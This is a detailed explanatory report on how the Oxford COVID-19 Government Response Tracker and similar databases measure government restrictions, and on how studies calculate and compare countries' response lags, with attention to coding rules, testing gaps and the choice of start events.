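# How quickly governments responded to COVID-19: differences between countries in the tracker data, and what they suggest for an AI crisis

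## What do government trackers record, and what is a response lag?

COVID-19 spread from China to almost every country in the first months of 2020. Governments closed schools and workplaces, banned gatherings, shut borders and ordered people to stay at home, on a scale that few of them had ever attempted. Some acted before they had found a case, while others waited for weeks after their first. Several research teams recorded these measures day by day, so anyone can now calculate how long governments took to respond in well over a hundred countries, and study why the delays differed and whether the differences mattered. The data also interest people who plan for other emergencies that cross borders, including an accident or attack involving artificial intelligence, because it is rare for nearly all governments to face the same threat within a few months.

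Four dates recur throughout this report. On 31 December 2019, health authorities in Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people in central China, reported a cluster of pneumonia cases of unknown cause. On 23 January 2020, the Chinese authorities sealed off the city. On 30 January, the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, declared a "public health emergency of international concern", then the highest alert it could give under international health law. On 11 March, 41 days after that declaration, its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, called the outbreak a pandemic, a term with no legal force of its own.

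### How the Oxford tracker works

Most research on how quickly governments responded to COVID-19 uses the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker (OxCGRT). According to the University of Oxford's *The tool that captured the global response to an unprecedented crisis*, the tracker began in March 2020, when the public policy scholars Thomas Hale and Anna Petherick noticed that their master's students came from around 50 countries and could therefore read a large share of government announcements. They launched it on 22 March, the day before the United Kingdom's first lockdown, with about 30 student volunteers and no budget.

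The data start on 1 January 2020, nearly twelve weeks before the launch, so volunteers must have reconstructed that period after the fact. Most of the dates needed to calculate delays fall within it. The team added separate scales for limits on gatherings and for stay-at-home orders in April, when it expanded its codebook.

The method hardly changed as the project grew. A trained volunteer searched government websites and news reports for a country and turned what its government had done into a number for each day. In *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*, the 2021 article presenting the data, Hale, Angrist and colleagues reported more than 400 volunteers who worked in 88 languages and covered over 180 countries. The volunteers coded 19 policy areas: eight kinds of closure and containment, four kinds of economic support and seven health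 measures.

Most of the 19 areas have an ordinal scale, whose levels are ranked but not necessarily evenly spaced. The scale for schools runs from 0 (no measures) through 1 (a recommendation to close, or opening with large changes) and 2 (compulsory closure of some types of school) to 3 (compulsory closure of all). Stay-at-home rules also have four levels. At level 2, people may leave home only for exercise, groceries and other essential trips, and at level 3 there are almost no exceptions. The levels for gatherings depend on the size limit, and the highest is a ban on groups of more than ten. The tracker records the other four areas, such as emergency spending on healthcare, in US dollars.

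Several coding rules affect the dates in the data. Coders entered each restriction from the day it took effect, not the day it was announced. Where rules differed within a country, they entered the strictest one in force anywhere and added a yes-or-no flag for whether it applied to the whole country. A lockdown of a single city is therefore recorded at the same level as a national lockdown, and only the flag distinguishes the two. Coders also attached a note and an archived copy of the source to each entry, so readers can check the decree or news report behind it.

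The notes are needed because rules at the same level can differ. France and the United Kingdom were both at level 2 for stay-at-home rules in spring 2020, but French residents had to fill in a form before leaving the house and British residents did not. The levels also don't measure enforcement or obedience, so a strict order is recorded the same way whether the government ignored it afterwards or sent out the police.

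Each entry was meant to be checked by a second coder, and in their 2021 article Hale and colleagues wrote that every data point was. The project's final paper, *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Petherick and colleagues, 2023), reports that a second person had checked only 66 per cent of all data points and 63 per cent of the national ones. Roughly a third of the entries therefore rest on one volunteer's reading, though how far coding errors and missed cases distort a lag is a separate problem.

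The team stopped its daily updates at the end of 2022 because, according to the Blavatnik School of Government (the Oxford school that ran the project), governments were by then changing their rules so rarely that a daily record had lost much of its value. The team kept collecting data into 2023 only for Chinese provinces, and published those figures separately. The school describes the final version, released in June 2023, as a permanent archive of 25 indicators for 185 countries and 210 states, provinces and cities from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2022, with over 8 million data points. It is free to download from the "covid-policy-dataset" repository on GitHub. The older working repository, "covid-policy-tracker", is still available with its full edit history, which helps when a study from 2020 and the final data disagree about a date.

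### From levels to a single score

Ladders of different heights do not add up, so the team converts each one to a scale from 0 to 100. The codebook's formula for one indicator in one country on one day is:

score = 100 × (v − 0.5 × (F − f)) / N

Here v is the level the coder entered and N is the indicator's highest level. F is 1 if the indicator has a coverage flag and 0 if it doesn't. The flag, f, is 1 when the measure covers the whole country and 0 when it covers only part of it. If v is 0, the score is 0 regardless of the flag.

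If a government has closed some types of school, but only in one region, then v = 2, N = 3 (the top of the school ladder), F = 1 (because the ladder has a flag) and f = 0 (because the closure isn't nationwide). The score is 100 × (2 − 0.5) / 3 = 50. If the same order covered the whole country, f would be 1 and the score would be 66.7. Partial coverage lowers the score by half a step on the ladder, however small the area covered. A sentence in the main text of the 2023 paper reverses this rule and subtracts the half-point from nationwide measures, but the formula and worked example in the paper's appendix agree with the calculation here, as does the 2021 article.

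The Stringency Index, which most studies use as their measure of strictness, is the plain average of nine such scores: the eight closure and containment indicators plus public information campaigns. Hale and colleagues work through one imaginary day:

| Indicator | Level | Highest level | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School closing | 2 | 3 | whole country | 66.7 |
| Workplace closing | 0 | 3 | none | 0 |
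| Cancelled public events | 2 | 2 | part | 75 |
| Limits on gatherings | 2 | 4 | part | 37.5 |
| Public transport closing | 0 | 2 | none | 0 |
| Stay-at-home rules | 1 | 3 | part | 16.7 |
| Limits on internal movement | 1 | 2 | whole country | 50 |
| Limits on international travel | 3 | 4 | no flag | 75 |
| Public information campaign | 2 | 2 | part | 75 |

The nine scores add up to about 395.8, and a ninth of that is 43.98.

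Because the index weights its indicators equally, an information campaign can add more to it than a stay-at-home order, even though the order restricts people more. A coordinated nationwide campaign scores 100 on its own scale and adds 11.1 points to the index. A nationwide stay-at-home order like the British or French ones, level 2 out of 3, scores 66.7 and adds 7.4. The team acknowledges this limitation, describing the indices as a convenient fixed set and urging researchers to choose and weight the indicators for their own question.

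To test how much the equal weights distort the scores, Hale and colleagues used an item response model, a technique from educational testing that estimates a pupil's ability from the answers to separate questions. They replaced the questions with policies and ability with strictness. The resulting scores correlated with the simple average at 0.98, so more sophisticated weights would hardly change how countries rank. But both calculations use the same scale for each policy, and neither can correct a scale that measures the wrong thing.

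Research on response speed often uses two broader indices. The Containment and Health Index adds measures such as testing, contact tracing and masks to the Stringency Index's nine indicators, and the Government Response Index also adds economic support. The components of both changed during the pandemic. For example, the team introduced a vaccination indicator in December 2020. Every country scores zero on it for spring 2020, which lowers all the early averages, so a score of 50 for March 2020 is slightly harder to reach in the final data than in the files researchers downloaded that summer. The Stringency Index has kept the same nine components since April 2020, which is a good reason to prefer it for studying the first wave.

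### Lists of policies instead of rows of days

OxCGRT has one row per country for each of the 1,096 days in the three years, and each row gives the level of every indicator on that day. Most other trackers have one entry per policy. CoronaNet, a project led by political scientists, lists each government policy in 195 countries, with details such as who enforces it, whether it is compulsory, and whether a travel ban applies to people coming in or going out. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, built a similar list with finer categories, but for only 56 countries, 33 of them European. ACAPS, a humanitarian analysis organisation based in Geneva, kept a list for people who plan relief work, and the WHO combined several teams' lists into one database under common headings.

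A researcher can convert either format into the other with some work, but each suits different questions. Daily rows suit questions such as "how strict was this country on 15 March?" and "on which day did it first pass 50?". Most statistical work on speed uses them because they are easy to match with daily counts of cases and deaths or with mobile-phone data on people's movements. They can also include informal steps that may never have been separate legal acts, such as a temporary limit on travel over a religious holiday.

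A list of policies, such as CoronaNet, is better for finding out exactly what a government did, for example whether the army enforced a curfew or which flights a ban covered. CoronaNet is also better for measuring the delay before a state of emergency, because OxCGRT has no indicator for that.

CoronaNet's team also publishes an index. In a comparison by Hale and colleagues, its average correlation with Oxford's index is 0.85 within countries over time, but only 0.275 across countries. The correlation across countries is low because the CoronaNet index is relative, so a government's score rises little if it closes schools after most others have. Nigeria and the United States both closed primary schools in March 2020, but the United States did so a few weeks earlier, and its score on the CoronaNet index is a full standard deviation higher. The Oxford team naturally presents this as an advantage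 of its own data. For studying delays, the team is right, because an index that already includes timing in its measure of strictness can't be used to date when a country became strict.

### Counting the days

A response lag is the number of days between a start event and an end event:

response lag = date of the end event − date of the start event

The lag is 0 if the two events fall on the same day and negative if the government acted first. Choosing the events is the hard part, and studies choose different ones.

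Researchers often start the lag at a country's first confirmed case, its first death, or the day it reached some number of either, such as the tenth death. Others start it at a date that all countries share, such as the WHO's declaration of 30 January. Researchers may end the lag at the first measure of any kind, a particular measure such as school closure, the day an index passes a chosen threshold, or a lockdown, meaning a national order to stay at home except for essential purposes, with non-essential businesses closed.

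Even the first case is hard to define. Secco and Conte (2022), in *To lockdown or not to lockdown*, tried to date the start of the epidemic in five European countries and found that a single definition was not enough. Italy's first recorded cases were Chinese tourists who had very probably caught the virus in China, so those cases did not prove that it was spreading in Italy. Germany had local transmission in January, in a Bavarian cluster of about 15 people, but the authorities contained it, and the wider outbreak began only at the end of February. Secco and Conte therefore distinguished three dates: the first local case, the first cluster, and the outbreak itself, when a significant number of cases led into exponential growth. For Germany, the choice moves the start by about a month. They also found that some sources date a measure by the government's decision and others by the day it took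 effect.

An invented country makes the size of the problem plain. Suppose its government starts screening air passengers on 3 February 2020. The first confirmed case, a returning traveller, follows on 10 February, the first local infection on 24 February and the first death on 9 March. One province closes all its schools on 2 March. On 12 March the government announces that every school in the country will close, and the order takes effect on 16 March. A lockdown begins on 23 March. The lags, in days, are these:

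| Start event | Airport screening (3 Feb) | Schools closed in one province (2 Mar) | Schools closed nationwide (16 Mar) | Lockdown (23 Mar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO declaration (30 Jan) | 4 | 32 | 46 | 53 |
| First confirmed case (10 Feb) | −7 | 21 | 35 | 42 |
| First local infection (24 Feb) | −21 | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| First death (9 Mar) | −35 | −7 | 7 | 14 |

Depending on the cell, the same government acted five weeks before it had to or took more than seven weeks. All the figures in the table are correct. A researcher can make this government look quick by counting from the first case to airport screening, or slow by counting from the WHO's declaration to lockdown. A claim that some country "took 53 days" therefore means little unless the researcher names both events.

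Schools have two columns because OxCGRT records the strictest rule in force anywhere in a country, even if it covers only one area. In this country, one province closes its schools on 2 March, so the school indicator jumps to its top level, 3, that day. A program that looks for the first day at level 3 returns 2 March. If it also requires the flag for whole-country coverage, it returns 16 March, two weeks later. A study based on press announcements would use 12 March instead.

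### Two clocks

The rows of that table also use two kinds of time. Counting from the WHO's declaration uses calendar time, so the count starts on the same date for every country. Counting from a country's own first case or first death uses epidemic time, which starts when the outbreak reaches a given stage there.

The same governments can rank in opposite orders by calendar date and by epidemic time. If the invented country had a neighbour that closed its schools nationwide on 20 March and had its first death on 30 March, the neighbour would be four days slower by the calendar. In epidemic time it would be far quicker, because it closed schools ten days before its first death, while the invented country closed them a week after its own.

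Whether to measure lag in epidemic time or calendar time depends on what a government could reasonably have reacted to. Epidemic time, counted from a point in the country's own outbreak, fits the idea that a country should act when the danger reaches it, and the WHO tailors its guidance to governments to the local course of a disease. But it makes countries that the virus reached late look faster, because their governments had weeks to watch what was happening elsewhere. A short or negative lag may reflect little more than a remote location or a small airport. Calendar time, counted from the same date for every country, takes into account that all governments could follow the same news from Wuhan, and later from Italy. But it treats a government with thousands of cases and one with none as if they faced the same decision on the same day. Careful studies report both measures, or hold one fixed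 while varying the other.

Calculating a lag also requires two dates, and some countries have only one. A government that never ordered a lockdown, or never reached the chosen score, has no end date and therefore no lag. Statisticians call such cases censored. Leaving these countries out makes governments as a group look faster than they were, because the omitted ones are the slowest on that measure. Using the last day of the data as their end date gives them an arbitrary lag. Event-history analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients survive, avoids both errors. For each day, it calculates what share of the governments that have not yet acted do so that day. Countries that never act remain in that group until the data end.

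## How many days did governments take to act?

On average, governments closed schools about two weeks after their first confirmed case and ordered a lockdown about three weeks after it. Those that imposed very strict restrictions typically did so 20 days after the first case. Some governments restricted daily life before they had confirmed any cases, while others kept schools open for more than two months after their first.

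Most of the figures come from three studies. *The relationship between time to a high COVID-19 response level and timing* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) used OxCGRT records for 148 countries from 1 January to 1 May 2020. *Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission* (Summan and Nandi, 2021) combined OxCGRT with the ACAPS list to find when countries introduced three national measures, up to the end of April. *Containing the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Siedschlag and Yan, 2020), a working paper that was not peer reviewed, followed 124 countries until 15 July.

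| Study | Start event | End event | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | First case | Stringency Index above 80 | Median 20, middle half 12 to 33, mean 26.0 |
| Ma and colleagues | First measure of any kind | Stringency Index above 80 | Median 47, middle half 18 to 61, mean 43.6 |
| Summan and Nandi | First case | National school closure (137 countries) | Mean 13.2 (7.3 from fifth case, 5.9 from tenth) |
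| Summan and Nandi | First case | Ban on non-essential travel from abroad (109 countries) | Mean 17.6 (11.5 from fifth case, 10.4 from tenth) |
| Summan and Nandi | First case | National lockdown (79 countries) | Mean 21.0 (14.8 from fifth case, 12.5 from tenth) |
| Siedschlag and Yan | First case | Country's own highest Government Response Index | Most often 30 to 40 |
| Siedschlag and Yan | First death | Country's own highest Government Response Index | Most often 20 to 30 |

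### What a score above 80 takes

A Stringency Index above 80 is a demanding end event. Under the index formula, a government scores 74 if, across the whole country, it closes every school and all non-essential workplaces, cancels public events, bans gatherings of more than ten, shuts its borders, runs a national information campaign and orders people to stay at home except for essential trips. To pass 80, it would also have to close public transport or forbid travel between regions, or take milder steps on both. The 20-day median is thus the time governments took to restrict nearly everything, which they usually did well after closing schools.

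The mean is six days higher than the median because a minority of governments took a very long time. A quarter needed 33 days or more. Some never reached an index of 80, so the median presumably covers only the governments that did. Ma and colleagues name Sweden and the United States as examples of those that fell short, but give no total.

### Schools first, lockdowns last

Governments tended to introduce measures in a similar order. In Summan and Nandi's averages, school closures came first, travel bans four days later and lockdowns more than three days after that. But the averages cover different sets of countries. In the data, 137 governments closed all schools and only 79 imposed a national lockdown, so the 21-day average for lockdowns leaves out every government that never ordered people to stay at home.

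In *Lockdown Strategies, Mobility Patterns and COVID-19*, Askitas, Tatsiramos and Verheyden (2020) plotted the days from first case to each of eight measures in 135 countries and found much the same order. Cancelled events and school closures came earliest, followed by limits on private gatherings and workplace closures. Stay-at-home rules, restrictions on internal movement and public transport closures came last. For every measure, the most common lag was close to zero days, but a smaller cluster of governments acted late in their epidemics.

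The most common lag can be near zero even when the average is two or three weeks. Many governments did something within days of their first case, and the slow ones pulled the average up. The studies also count different measures. The lowest level on the scale that Askitas and colleagues built from OxCGRT is a recommendation for part of the country, while Summan and Nandi counted only national measures and ignored lockdowns shorter than 72 hours.

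The estimated wait before governments acted depends on which case the count starts from. Counting from the fifth case instead of the first cuts each of the three averages by about six days, and counting from the tenth cuts them by another one to two. The gaps between measures hardly change. Lockdowns come about eight days after school closures when counted from the first case, and a little under seven when counted from the tenth.

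There are reasons to count from either the first or the tenth confirmed case. The first was often a single returning traveller who was isolated, and it may be unfair to expect a government to close its schools over one patient. Ten cases are better evidence that the disease is spreading. But a country with few tests could have had hundreds of infections by the time it confirmed ten, so counting from the tenth would make its government look prompt.

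The regional averages, which pool all three measures, differ far more than the averages for single measures. Counted from the first case, governments took an average of about 7 days in Sub-Saharan Africa, 9 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 15 in the Middle East and North Africa, 19 in Europe and Central Asia, 38 in South Asia, and 40 in East Asia and the Pacific. North America's average of 23 days is based on only three observations. Counted from the tenth case, the average falls to 2 days in Sub-Saharan Africa but only to 32 in East Asia and the Pacific. East Asia and the Pacific ranks slowest even though it includes several of the governments most alert to the outbreak in January. One possible reason is that its first cases came early.

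### First restrictions and strictest restrictions

Siedschlag and Yan distinguished the start of a government's response from its peak. They dated the start by the first of seven domestic measures, such as school closures and limits on travel within the country, and did not count border controls or information campaigns. Most governments adopted one of these measures soon after their country's first case, and most did so before its first death.

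Their statistical model, a form of event-history analysis, uses one row per country for each day until the first domestic restriction. It has 1,445 rows for 90 countries, so the average time between the first case and that restriction was about 16 days. This average covers only governments that acted after their first case.

The peak is the day the Government Response Index reached its highest value in a country before mid-July. Governments most often reached it 30 to 40 days after the first case and 20 to 30 days after the first death. Dividing rows by countries, as before, gives higher averages, about 54 and 36 days, because some governments reached their peak months after the rest.

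Response time can also be measured to the day a country reached its own highest score, instead of a fixed score. The highest score was close to 100 in some countries and around 60 in others, so a government that never went beyond moderate measures could reach its maximum quickly and count as fast. The advantage is that every country has a maximum, so Sweden and the United States, which a threshold of 80 excludes, stay in the data.

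### Lags below zero

Many governments acted before their first recorded case, so their lags are negative. *Investigation of the Importance of Climatic Factors in COVID-19 Worldwide Intensity* (Tzampoglou and Loukidis, 2020) uses the term "negative" delay for governments that took their first measures one or two months before that case.

Most of these early measures were inexpensive and aimed at travellers. Siedschlag and Yan found that the Government Response Index was already above zero in most countries on or before the day of the first case, mainly because governments had restricted flights to and from China and begun information campaigns. Among the eight measures whose lags Askitas and colleagues plotted, only international travel controls have two peaks, one of them well before the first case. For *COVID-19 pandemic spread against countries' non-pharmaceutical interventions responses*,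 Xylogiannopoulos, Karampelas and Alhajj (2021) collected dates by hand for 48 countries, largely from official gazettes and government websites. In their table, Iceland advised against travel to China 36 days before its first case.

The four groups into which Ma and colleagues sorted countries show how large these head starts were. They grouped the countries by the date of the first measure of any kind, meaning the first day with a Stringency Index above zero, and not by the date of the first case:

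| First measure | Countries | Mean days from first measure to index above 80 | Mean days from first case to index above 80 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 13 January | 6 | 84.6 | 48.1 | 36.5 |
| 13 January to 12 February | 74 | 58.0 | 29.9 | 28.1 |
| 13 February to 11 March | 45 | 26.7 | 22.0 | 4.7 |
| After 11 March | 23 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 0 |

If both averages cover the same countries, the difference between them is the average time from a government's first measure to its first case. For the 74 governments that started between 13 January and 12 February, that was four weeks. For the 23 that started after 11 March, most of them in eastern and western Africa, the first measure and first case came at about the same time.

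The first six governments to act, mainly in Asia, did so before 13 January but took longest to pass 80 on the index. Two of them, Japan and Singapore, kept their restrictions low or moderate for a long time. Countries that started before 11 March also began with small measures. Their average index on the first day of their response was between 9 and 12, roughly what a single indicator at its top level adds, compared with 20 for countries that started after 11 March.

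Some governments imposed even strict measures before the first death. *Changes in mobility patterns in Europe during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) compares eleven countries and lists Denmark, Iceland, Norway and Poland among those that locked down before anyone had died. Poland is a borderline case, because its lockdown and its first death both fell on 13 March, nine days after its first case. The paper has no lockdown date for Iceland, either because the government never ordered one or because the researchers could not find the date, so Iceland's place on the list is doubtful.

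Researchers have handled negative lags in ways that hide them. Summan and Nandi entered a delay of zero whenever a government acted before the first, fifth or tenth case. A government that closed its borders a month before that case therefore counts the same as one that closed them on the day, and the average delays come out longer than the true ones. The model in Siedschlag and Yan works only with positive durations, so it covers 90 of their 124 countries when it measures the time to the first domestic restriction. The other 34, more than a quarter of the sample, had presumably acted on or before the day of their first case, so the model leaves out the quickest governments.

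Counting from a calendar date avoids the problem, since no government acted before that date. *Trading Health for Wealth* covers China and 37 members of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and counts from 1 January 2020. The first response came an average of 31 days later, at the beginning of February, when many of these countries had no confirmed cases.

### Fixing the day and comparing strictness

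Researchers can also choose a day and compare how strict governments were by then, instead of counting the days until each one reached a chosen level of strictness. Every country has a score on that day, so this method needs no end date and can include governments that acted early and those that never became strict.

*Containing COVID-19* (Koh, Alikhan and colleagues, 2020) compares each country's Stringency Index on the seventh day after its first case with the highest index it had reached by 20 May 2020. To limit the effect of missed infections, it includes only countries that had carried out more than 20,000 tests per million people, with an exception for China. Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom, the United States and China all had low scores on day seven and much stricter restrictions later. Peru and Turkey were already strict by day seven, and Peru announced a full lockdown nine days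 after its first case.

Brunei and Hong Kong were relatively strict on day seven but never adopted extreme measures. Brunei closed schools and mosques, banned mass gatherings and restricted international travel within about ten days of its first case on 9 March, but left businesses open. Its index peaked at 63.8, not far above Sweden's 58.1. Because neither country reached 80, researchers who count the days to that score would have no lag to report for either, and would miss that Brunei reached its moderate level almost at once while Sweden took much longer.

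*Quantifying Policy Responses to a Global Emergency* (2020) averages the Stringency Index for each of 59 countries over the 30 days before the country first recorded three deaths in a day. Deaths are harder to miss than mild infections, so they are a steadier reference point. However, a 30-day average mixes speed with strictness. A government that held its index at 20 for all 30 days gets the same average as one that did nothing for 15 days and then held it at 40 for the other 15.

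Comparing governments on the same day of their epidemics does not remove the effect of when the virus arrived. With the first-case dates that Xylogiannopoulos and colleagues used, the seventh day fell on 7 February in the United Kingdom and on 19 March in Turkey. The Turkish government therefore had nearly six more weeks of other countries' experience to draw on, and by then the WHO had called the outbreak a pandemic and Italy was in lockdown.

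### Why countries reached later look faster

France and Turkey both closed their schools on 16 March 2020, but in the data of Xylogiannopoulos and colleagues, France's lag from the first case is 51 days and Turkey's is 4. The whole difference comes from the date of the first case, recorded as 25 January in France and 12 March in Turkey. Italy closed its schools earlier, on 4 March, with a lag of 33 days. The United Kingdom closed its schools on 20 March, only four days after Turkey, with a lag of 49 days.

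If governments act at about the same time, as most did in March 2020, the lag between a country's first case and its government's response is a day shorter for each day later the first case comes.

The groups of Ma and colleagues fit this explanation. The average lag from the first case to a score above 80 falls steadily from 48 days for governments that started before 13 January to 13 days for those that started after 11 March, but the dates on which the groups passed 80 are much closer together. Counting from the middle of each window, governments that started between 13 January and 12 February passed 80 around 26 March on average, and those that started between 13 February and 11 March did so around 24 March. These dates are rough estimates, because the starting dates are probably not spread evenly within each window.

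Summan and Nandi tested the same pattern while holding constant other characteristics, including region, income, population and type of government. For each extra day before a country's first case, its odds of a lockdown within 30 days were about 7 per cent higher. (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) A country whose first case came a month later therefore had about seven and a half times the odds. The estimate for school closures was almost identical.

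They interpreted this as a benefit of warning, because a later arrival may give a government time to prepare its policies and win public support for them. That is plausible, but the lags alone can't separate it from the effect of the calendar. A government that used the extra weeks to prepare would have the same short lag as one that simply copied its neighbours in mid-March. Telling them apart requires a model that follows each government day by day and includes both its own cases and other governments' decisions. Without such a model, the 7-day average for Sub-Saharan Africa and the 19-day average for Europe and Central Asia are weak evidence that African governments were quicker to decide.

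## How far can the lag figures be trusted?

East Asia and the Pacific was the slowest region to respond when the lag is measured from the first confirmed case. Its governments took about 40 days on average to close schools, ban travel or order a lockdown, according to Summan and Nandi, while governments in Sub-Saharan Africa took 7 days. Yet East Asia has a reputation for responding fastest, and Ma and colleagues, who used much the same data, note that the controls that worked in Singapore, Japan and China came later in Europe and the United States.

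Much of the contradiction arises because the virus reached some countries early. Thailand reported the first case outside China on 13 January 2020, and Japan and South Korea had confirmed their first cases by 20 January, so a school closure in any of these countries in mid-March would have a lag of about two months.

The rest probably comes from the choice of measures. Summan and Nandi counted only three, and each had to cover the whole country. A government that barred travellers from one Chinese province, tested people with symptoms, traced their contacts and isolated them had taken none of the three. The Stringency Index also leaves out testing and contact tracing, which enter only OxCGRT's broader indices. Summan and Nandi describe South Korea and Singapore as relying on testing, tracing and isolation, with moderate distancing.

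In their regressions, which hold constant the date of the first case, income, population and several other characteristics, the odds that an East Asian or Pacific country closed all its schools within 30 days were 0.29 times those of a North American one. So early arrival doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. But this is a rough check, because the North American group contains very few countries, the confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.93, and the difference isn't statistically significant with a 45-day limit.

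### Cases that nobody found

A country's lag gets shorter with every day that the virus goes undetected there. Suppose two neighbours have their first infections on the same day and both close their schools on 15 March, but one confirms its first case on 10 February and the other on 5 March. Their lags are 34 days and 10 days. The country that detected the virus later looks more than three times as fast, although both governments acted at the same point in their epidemics. These errors don't cancel out across countries, because they consistently make governments that tested little look faster.

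The first confirmed case can come weeks after the first infection, as it did in France. The country's first official case dates from 24 January 2020, but *Covid-19: Early Cases and Disease Spread* reports that doctors later tested stored samples and found the virus in one taken on 27 December 2019 from a patient with a flu-like illness. Counted from that date, France's lag before closing its schools on 16 March would be 80 days instead of 52. Xylogiannopoulos and colleagues give 51 days because they dated the first case to 25 January.

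It is doubtful that the virus was already spreading in France at that point. Samples from 58 patients in intensive care with pneumonia between 2 December and 16 January all tested negative. *Emergency department CT examinations demonstrate no evidence of early viral circulation* reviewed chest scans of 49,311 patients at 61 French emergency departments, from roughly the six months before the first lockdown. Signs of COVID-19 became markedly more common only from 17 February. Radiologists found just four scans typical of COVID-19 from before February. Hospital records showed that three of those patients had influenza, and the fourth never received a diagnosis.

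German evidence also points away from early spread, though not firmly. According to *Virological COVID-19 surveillance in Bavaria, Germany suggests no SARS-CoV-2 spread*, 260 throat swabs taken before the country's first official case on 27 January were all negative. But the programme's other 350 swabs were also negative, even though sampling continued into early April, when Bavaria had a large outbreak. Since the programme missed the virus in March, it could easily have missed a few infections in January.

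In the United States, the larger problem was the infections after the first confirmed case. Perkins, Cavany and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States*, used a transmission model to estimate how many infections the authorities had missed before they declared a national emergency in March. They concluded that testing may have found fewer than 10 per cent of locally acquired symptomatic infections over a month, though they stress that the estimate is imprecise.

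The flu season made the virus harder to detect. According to *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19*, none of the American systems that tracked respiratory illness showed an unusual trend in the early weeks, even in Seattle, which had an early cluster. When Santa Clara County in California tested patients at four urgent care centres between 5 and 14 March, about 8 per cent of those with respiratory symptoms had COVID-19.

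It is less clear how much the authorities missed in January. *Molecular evidence of SARS-CoV-2 in New York before the first pandemic wave* reports traces of the virus in New York City samples from late January, more than a month before the state's first reported case. Without complete genomes, the researchers could not tell whether those infections led to the outbreak in March. However, the Bavarian paper cites a study that found no positives among 11,400 samples from six American states, collected in the month after the first US case. Most likely, there were scattered infections in January, and serious under-detection began in late February.

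Starting the count at the tenth case makes the lag less sensitive to a single traveller, but it still depends on testing. Suppose infections double every three days. If a country finds one infection in ten, it confirms its tenth case when about 100 people have been infected, roughly ten days after the tenth infection. If it finds half of them, the delay is only three days. Testing alone would then make the measured lags of two governments that behaved identically differ by seven days, about as long as the average interval between school closures and lockdowns.

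### What counting from the first death corrects

A lag counted from the first death depends less on how widely a country tested, because severely ill people usually reach a hospital and a doctor has to record a cause of death. It still depends on testing to some extent. *Post-mortem Histopathological and Molecular Analyses of the Very First Documented COVID-19-Related Death* describes a man in the Balkans who had not travelled abroad and who died on 5 February 2020 after five days of severe respiratory symptoms. Doctors learned that he had COVID-19 only when they later tested fluid taken from his eye at the post-mortem, and they believe his was the first COVID-19 death in Europe.

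The first death also comes late in an epidemic. If one infection in 200 is fatal, a country will on average have had about 200 infections by the time of the first fatal one, and that patient then takes weeks to die. In a young population, where a smaller share of infections is fatal, the number of infections would be much higher. Two countries may therefore be at quite different stages of their epidemics on the day of their first death.

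A more awkward problem is that governments influence the date of the first death. A government that suppresses the virus in February postpones its country's first death, perhaps by months, which makes every later restriction look early. A country with no deaths has no start date, so a study that counts from the first death must drop some of the most successful governments. Counting from the first confirmed case has the same weakness to a smaller degree, because border controls can delay that case.

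### What the coders entered

The start dates of restrictions also contain errors. OxCGRT codes the strictest rule in force anywhere in a country and subtracts half a step if the rule is only regional, which is a small correction for a large country. A government that imposed every domestic restriction at its highest level in only one province, closed its borders and ran a national information campaign would score 84.7 by the index formula. That is above the threshold of 80 that Ma and colleagues used, although most of its people could still go to work and school.

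Real cases are less extreme, but Hale and colleagues warn that a country with weak national rules will have a high overall score if one region has strong rules. For this reason, they coded the states of Brazil and the United States separately, and they suggest that researchers studying large, varied countries use a weighted average of the regions. Ma and colleagues name China as a country where this scoring rule might have biased their results.

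The same level can also cover different policies, including successive policies in one country. France and the United Kingdom both "reached level 2" for stay-at-home orders, although the French order came with a compulsory form and the British one was looser. A government that bans arrivals from one country in March and from another in April stays at level 3 throughout, so a researcher has to read the coders' notes to date the April ban.

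Small changes in the index can determine when a country crosses a threshold. Extending a ban on public events from one region to the whole country adds 2.8 points, enough to take a score from 78 to above 80. Hale and colleagues caution against reading much into single-digit changes, which may reflect only a marginal difference in coverage. This is a good reason to repeat an analysis at 70 and 75 before trusting it at 80.

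Gaps in the data can also move the date. OxCGRT counts a missing indicator as zero in its index, which can lower a country's score by up to 11.1 points. The team chose this rule to avoid guessing, and it also publishes a version that carries recent values forward. Ma and colleagues treated sudden dips as missing entries and smoothed them with a moving average. For China, where the stay-at-home indicator was blank from 3 February to 7 April, they looked up the rules and filled in the level.

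Smoothing is harmless if it only fills dips, but smoothing a whole series also makes real jumps look gradual. If a government's score rises from 40 to 85 overnight, the average of the latest seven days does not pass 80 until six days later.

OxCGRT does not score enforcement, so even when the dates are correct, two governments with the same lag may have changed daily life by different amounts. Summan and Nandi tried to separate strict lockdowns from ordinary ones, counting a lockdown as strict if it had tight rules on leaving home or was enforced with a curfew, fines or soldiers. Among countries that acted within 30 days of their first case, time spent at home rose by 9.4 per cent after a strict lockdown and by 6.7 per cent after an ordinary one. The difference is in the expected direction, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it may be due to chance.

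### Do the trackers agree?

The most direct way to test the dates is to look up the same measure in several databases. Shen, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring non-pharmaceutical public health interventions during the COVID-19 pandemic*, did this for the first international border restriction in Morocco, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. They used five trackers: OxCGRT, CoronaNet, ACAPS, the Vienna list and HIT-COVID, a project based at Johns Hopkins University. They chose border restrictions because these are fairly easy to define and every tracker records them.

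Two trackers agreed on both the date and the travellers affected in only two cases, New Zealand's ban on arrivals from China and South Korea's ban on arrivals from Hubei. Shen and colleagues suspect that the trackers would agree even less on lockdowns, a word that people have used for curfews, sealed-off cities and the sheltering of vulnerable groups.

Trackers disagree partly because they define policies differently, so one team may count a visa restriction that another ignores. Coders also make mistakes. Governments overwrite their web pages, so a volunteer may find an updated rule and enter it as a new one. *Harmonizing government responses to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Cheng, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2024) describes how the CoronaNet team merged eight datasets and found that coders had sometimes entered the day they opened a page as the policy's start date. Such errors make a government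 look slower than it was.

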